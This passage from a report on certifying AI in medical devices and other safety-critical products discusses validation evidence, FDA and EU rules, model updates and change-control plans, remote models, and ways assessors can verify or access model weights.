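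Wong and colleagues found the problem from the model's outputs and patients' records alone, but by then hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. Black-box evidence can reveal this kind of failure with few resources, as long as someone independent collects it before the model is widely used.

### How much evidence do cleared devices have?

Few authorised devices have published evidence as good as IDx-DR's. In *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated*, Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) found no clinical validation for 226 (43%) of the 521 devices they checked on the FDA's list. Validation used past records for 144 devices and followed patients forward in time for 148. Only 22 had been through a randomised trial.

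The FDA sees confidential submissions, so a device may have evidence behind it even if none has been published. But without publications, hospitals can't check whether the test patients resembled their own. A hospital that can't see the weights, the training data or the test results has to trust the FDA's decision.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) counted recalls among 950 authorised devices. Sixty devices (6%) had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation.

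That association is a good reason to ask for clinical studies, but it doesn't prove that the missing studies caused the recalls. Companies that skip studies may differ in other ways, and some recalls concern hardware or ordinary code. The 6% is also a poor measure of how many devices are unsafe, because a company recalls a device only after somebody notices a fault. When a scan-reading device misses a tumour, the patient may not find out for a year, and people may never connect the late diagnosis to the device's error.

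### The European position

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into Class IIa or higher, and into Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From Class IIa upward, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The maker must present a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after the device goes on sale. Makers can use data from an equivalent device only if they meet strict conditions, whereas the American 510(k) route centres on equivalence to an older device.

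The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in such devices as high-risk. It adds duties on data quality, records, accuracy and human oversight, and gives authorities some rights of access. Users must be able to interpret a high-risk system's output well enough to use it properly, but neither law requires makers to use models whose inner workings people can read.

### Should regulators insist on models that people can read?

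Some researchers think regulators should require interpretable models. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that people wrongly assume they must give up accuracy to get a readable model. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age and blood pressure, a simple scoring system often performs about as well as a neural network. Choosing the opaque model then makes errors harder to find without a meaningful gain in accuracy. Explanations added afterwards don't solve this problem, because they may not match what the model did.

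*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models trained on hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia. The models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers could see the mistake and remove it in a readable model, which was about as accurate as the opaque ones they compared it with.

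This mistake would have improved the model's score in ordinary black-box testing on past records, since asthma patients in the test records survived more often too. A tester could have exposed it by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall, but only if they had thought to check asthma. A prospective trial might have revealed the harm only after the model had changed how doctors treated patients.

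London (2019), by contrast, argues against requiring explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors often can't explain how their own treatments work, and medicine has a long history of convincing explanations for treatments that careful measurement showed to be useless or harmful. On this view, regulators should require strong evidence of accuracy for a defined use, not an explanation that may only seem reassuring.

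The disadvantage of requiring a readable model depends on how much accuracy is lost. If a readable model finds 88% of tumours and an opaque one finds 92% (invented figures), the readable model misses 400 more out of every 10,000 tumours. It could still be the better choice if understanding it helped doctors catch over 400 more of its misses than they would of the opaque model's. Regulators can check this with a reader study, which measures how many tumours doctors find with each model.

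For models that use tables of patient data, it seems reasonable to ask the maker to compare the opaque model with a good readable one, and to justify the opacity if the two perform equally well. For scans, where a single pixel means nothing, measured performance should carry more weight. But the asthma example is a reason to measure performance on patients whose care the model influences, at first with doctors who are free to overrule it.

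## What happens when the model is updated, or its supplier controls access?

When a hospital measures the accuracy of a model that reads scans, the result applies only to the version tested and the mix of patients it was tested on. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged afterwards. Suppliers of learned components often want to retrain them as they collect more data. Each new version needs its own evidence, and a supplier that controls access to the model also controls how much of that evidence an assessor can collect.

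### Why a small correction can spread

The two-neuron network used earlier to explain formal verification shows how a correction in one place can cause an error in another. With its output weights written out, it computes

y = w₁ × max(0, x) + w₂ × max(0, −x)

and both weights equal 1. Suppose the developers who wanted it to compute the square of x retrain it on its mistake at x = 0.5, and training lowers w₁ to 0.5. The network now correctly outputs 0.25 there, but at x = 1, where it used to be right, it outputs 0.5 instead of 1. Its outputs for negative x haven't changed, because they depend only on w₂.

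In a large network, changing a single weight can affect the output for a huge range of images, and nobody can identify them all by reading the weights. A better average can also hide new failures. Suppose the old pedestrian detector missed 50 people in 10,000 encounters and the new one misses 40. The new version may have found 30 of the people the old one missed, but missed 20 whom the old one found. If most of those 20 were in wheelchairs, the update made the car more dangerous for wheelchair users.

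### What evidence carries over

Engineers usually begin with regression tests, running the old tests on the new version. This is easy for a detector because its outputs don't affect what the camera recorded. If 6,000 recorded encounters contain 55 images each, a computer that processes ten images a second can replay them all in about nine hours. If the new version finds everyone, the zero-failure bound supports the original claim of fewer than 1 miss in 2,000 without relying on the old version's record. Replaying recordings works less well for a component that steers, because a different steering decision would have changed what the camera recorded next.

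Recorded tests lose their value if the supplier trains on them. Even if it doesn't, it can keep retraining until a version passes. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a supplier tries 20 such versions and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The assessor should therefore ask how many versions the supplier tried, and keep some test encounters that the supplier has never seen.

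Under Levy and Perl's scheme, a retest against the same failure limit and range of disturbances either confirms or invalidates the certificate. Keeping the limit fixed would stop a supplier from relaxing it when an update performs poorly, but a retest can still fail a good model or pass a bad one by chance.

Deaths are too rare to retest overnight, so a car maker would like to count the old version's miles towards the new version's record. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to allow this. The assessor has to state a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has already driven the 69 million miles without a death that an assessor with 90% starting confidence needs to be 95% confident that it is no deadlier than human drivers. The number of further miles needed for the same claim about the new version depends heavily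 on the stated probability:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The method assumes the worst about any remaining doubt: that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous. The old version's clean record can't count against that possibility, because an almost perfect car would also have had a clean record, so only the new version's own miles can. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in the old version even increase the number the new one needs.

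If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the old version's assessment started from strong confidence in its design, while the new version's starts only from a comparison. Confidence of 99% is hard to justify after retraining, because the network may have got worse on inputs that no regression test includes. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, except that the assessor has to state how likely it is that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one.

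### Approving changes in advance

An American medical-device maker normally needs a new FDA submission before making a significant change to a device. It can avoid this by having the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, eight months after the first final version.

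*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists three parts of the plan. First, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release each update, with the pass marks fixed in advance. The tests must also check that performance has not fallen in areas the update wasn't meant to affect. Finally, the maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

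Under such a plan, a maker could retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not add a new kind of prediction. A maker could extend a skin-lesion tool to more smartphones with good enough cameras, but not add heat imaging or offer a tool designed for doctors directly to patients. The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance also addresses automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals. A maker that departs from its plan risks making the device illegal to sell.

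The FDA doesn't intend to re-review updates made under an authorised plan. In effect, it approves the test beforehand and relies on the maker to run it properly. One safeguard against gradual decline is that a company claiming equivalence to an updated device must compare its own device with the version the FDA authorised before the plan's changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the updated version.

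*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes such an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also compared the two versions' results for subgroups to confirm that the new one was not meaningfully worse.

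Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found them for only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers could not identify why so few makers used them. One obstacle for a company that buys a closed model is that it can't describe how the supplier will retrain the model unless the supplier agrees to a procedure.

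The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the maker defined the change in advance and documented it for the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

### Models that run on the supplier's servers

A change control plan assumes that the device maker decides when the model changes. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company can replace it overnight. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell prime numbers from composite ones. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. Customers who asked for "GPT-4" without specifying a version could have received either, depending on the date.

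Many suppliers let customers request a particular dated version of a model, which is called version pinning. Pinning keeps planned updates from changing the model a customer uses, but the answers can still change if the supplier alters the software around the weights. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had degraded some of its Claude models' answers over the preceding weeks. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to one model went to servers configured for something else.

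A hospital can check for unannounced changes to a model by sending it the same 300 stored scans every day. If an update changes 1% of answers, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will differ. This works only if the service always gives the same answer to the same scan. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the hospital would have to compare their error rates instead, which takes many more cases.

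Outages also limit how reliable a safety function can be. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If emergencies arrive at random, 1 in 1,000 will occur while it is down. A safety function that depends on the service therefore cannot have a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻³, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, however accurate the model is.

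Suppliers also retire old versions. A hospital may keep a scanner for ten years and an airline may fly an aircraft for thirty, but a pinned model may be available for only a year or two. When the supplier retires it, the manufacturer would have to gather evidence for a replacement on the supplier's timetable or withdraw the function.

Regulators have accepted some medical software that runs remotely. Viz.ai's software, for example, analyses brain scans in the cloud and alerts specialists to possible strokes. But Viz.ai controls its own model and is accountable to the FDA for changes to it, and doctors still read the scans as usual. Relying on another company's general-purpose model is riskier, and no car, aviation or nuclear regulator appears to have approved a life-safety function that depends on one.

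The closest medical case may be UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. IntuitionLabs describes it as the first medical software to use language models that deal directly with patients. That is hard to reconcile with the Congressional Research Service's finding that the agency appeared not to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026. Both may be true if the language model handles only the conversation. Either way, the clearance doesn't show that a regulator would accept a model whose supplier can change it without approval.

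### Proving which model is running

A car maker whose model is stored in a fixed file can identify that file by a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from its entire contents. Changing a single weight produces a different hash. The assessor records the hash in the certificate, and the factory checks that each car's file matches. The check takes seconds and reveals nothing useful about the weights. The hashes should also cover the software that resizes images and sets detection thresholds, because changes there can alter the outputs.

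A hash alone can't verify a remote model, because the supplier could send the certified model's hash while running another model. Hardware attestation makes this harder. A chip on the server calculates the hash of the software and model the server has loaded, then signs the result with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The customer sends a random number for the chip to include, so the supplier can't reuse an old reply.

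Attestation adds little delay. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that the protected mode of one common AI chip slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Attestation's weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from protected servers with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack required physical access, which a supplier has to its own servers. Attestation therefore protects better against a supplier's mistakes than against its dishonesty.

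A zero-knowledge proof can show that an output came from a particular set of weights without relying on a trusted chip. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For a given input, it then calculates a proof that anyone can check without learning the weights. The calculations use whole numbers, so the assessor has to test the whole-number version of the network, not one that uses ordinary decimal arithmetic.

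These proofs take a lot of computing. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) reported 88.3 seconds to prove one classification of a very small image by a network with 15 million parameters, and about 0.06 seconds to check the proof. *zkPyTorch* (2025) reported proving times of 2.2 seconds for a network of the same basic design, and 150 seconds for each word or word fragment from a language model with 8 billion parameters. A detector that processes ten images a second has a tenth of a second for each, so even the 2.2-second proof takes 22 times as long as the time available.

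Spot checks are more practical. The supplier could commit to a record of every input and output, and the hospital could later pick 300 entries at random and ask for a proof of each. If all 300 proofs are valid, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the outputs came from a different model. The proofs would take 11 minutes at 2.2 seconds each. They would not reveal whether the certified model misses tumours, because they only confirm which model was running.

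### When European law gives access to the weights

The EU's AI Act lets some assessors, called notified bodies, make a reasoned request for a closed model and its parameters, but only if all other reasonable means prove insufficient. Under the Act's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the maker's documents and, where relevant, can have full access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the maker's are unsatisfactory. Laws protecting trade secrets still apply.

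This order makes sense for most learned components, because data and test results are usually better evidence of reliability than weights are. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of medical-device notified bodies, also stresses access to makers' data and, if necessary, to independent datasets for further testing.

The right doesn't extend to all four industries. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps it for products in Section A of the Act's Annex I, including medical devices that need a notified body's certificate. Cars and aircraft are in Section B, where only a few articles of the Act apply and none gives an assessor access to weights. The EU plans to add requirements like the Act's to the separate laws for these products, but the articles it intends to copy cover matters such as data, records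 and accuracy, not access to the model. Annex I doesn't list nuclear plants. Some of their AI might count as high-risk because it helps supply electricity, but the maker would then assess it without a notified body.

Market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, have a separate power under Article 74(13) to obtain a high-risk system's source code if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The 2026 amendments did not change this article. It refers to source code, while Annex VII explicitly mentions parameters, so a maker might argue that the article doesn't cover weights.

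These powers will matter little for medical devices until the high-risk rules apply to them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. But the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. If a maker lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without new certification until the design changes significantly. This gives makers a reason to put off updates, including ones that would make a device safer.

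The Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. This could help a device maker obtain test records or advance notice of updates, although it doesn't guarantee access to weights. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may convert its system to high-risk use, which a general-purpose supplier can easily do in its terms.

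The rules for medical devices may still change. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it can then limit some of the AI Act's duties, including those on supplier contracts. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the list of laws in Annex I as part of a wider reform of medical-device rules. If legislators moved medical devices to Section B of that annex, as they did with machinery in 2026, notified bodies would lose their right under the Act to request the weights.

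### Why suppliers refuse, and what they might accept

Suppliers have several reasons to keep weights secret. Training may have cost millions, and anyone who copies the file gets the result for almost nothing. An attacker with the weights can calculate damaging inputs directly, as researchers did with the darkened road photograph. The weights may reveal private or licensed training data. A supplier that sells mostly to other markets may also not want the legal liability of life-safety use. The first three reasons justify limiting who sees the weights and how, but not keeping every assessor out. Wanting to avoid liability is a reason not to sell the model for life-safety use at all.

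Escrow mainly protects the buyer against losing the model. The supplier deposits the weights, software and training records with a third party, which releases them if the supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws the product. The contract could also require their release after a fatal accident. The third party should check the deposit by running the model and comparing its outputs and hash with those of the certified version. Otherwise, the buyer may find out only in an emergency that a file is missing. Escrow works for a detector that fits on a car's computer, but a hospital might not be able to run a very large language model even if it received the weights.

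Before approval, the assessor can examine the model on site by bringing test images to the supplier's premises, running the agreed analyses on the supplier's computers and leaving with only the results. The assessor should choose the images itself and check that the model's hash matches the product's. Each visit covers only one version, so a supplier that releases monthly updates would need to host assessors regularly or let them work through a secure remote connection.

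An independent laboratory could hold the weights and a private collection of test encounters, and retest each update before release on behalf of many buyers. In cryptography, companies seeking validation under the American standard FIPS 140 already give their source code to accredited laboratories, which report to the government. The supplier would probably pay for the tests, so the regulator should choose the laboratory and receive every result, including those for versions that failed.
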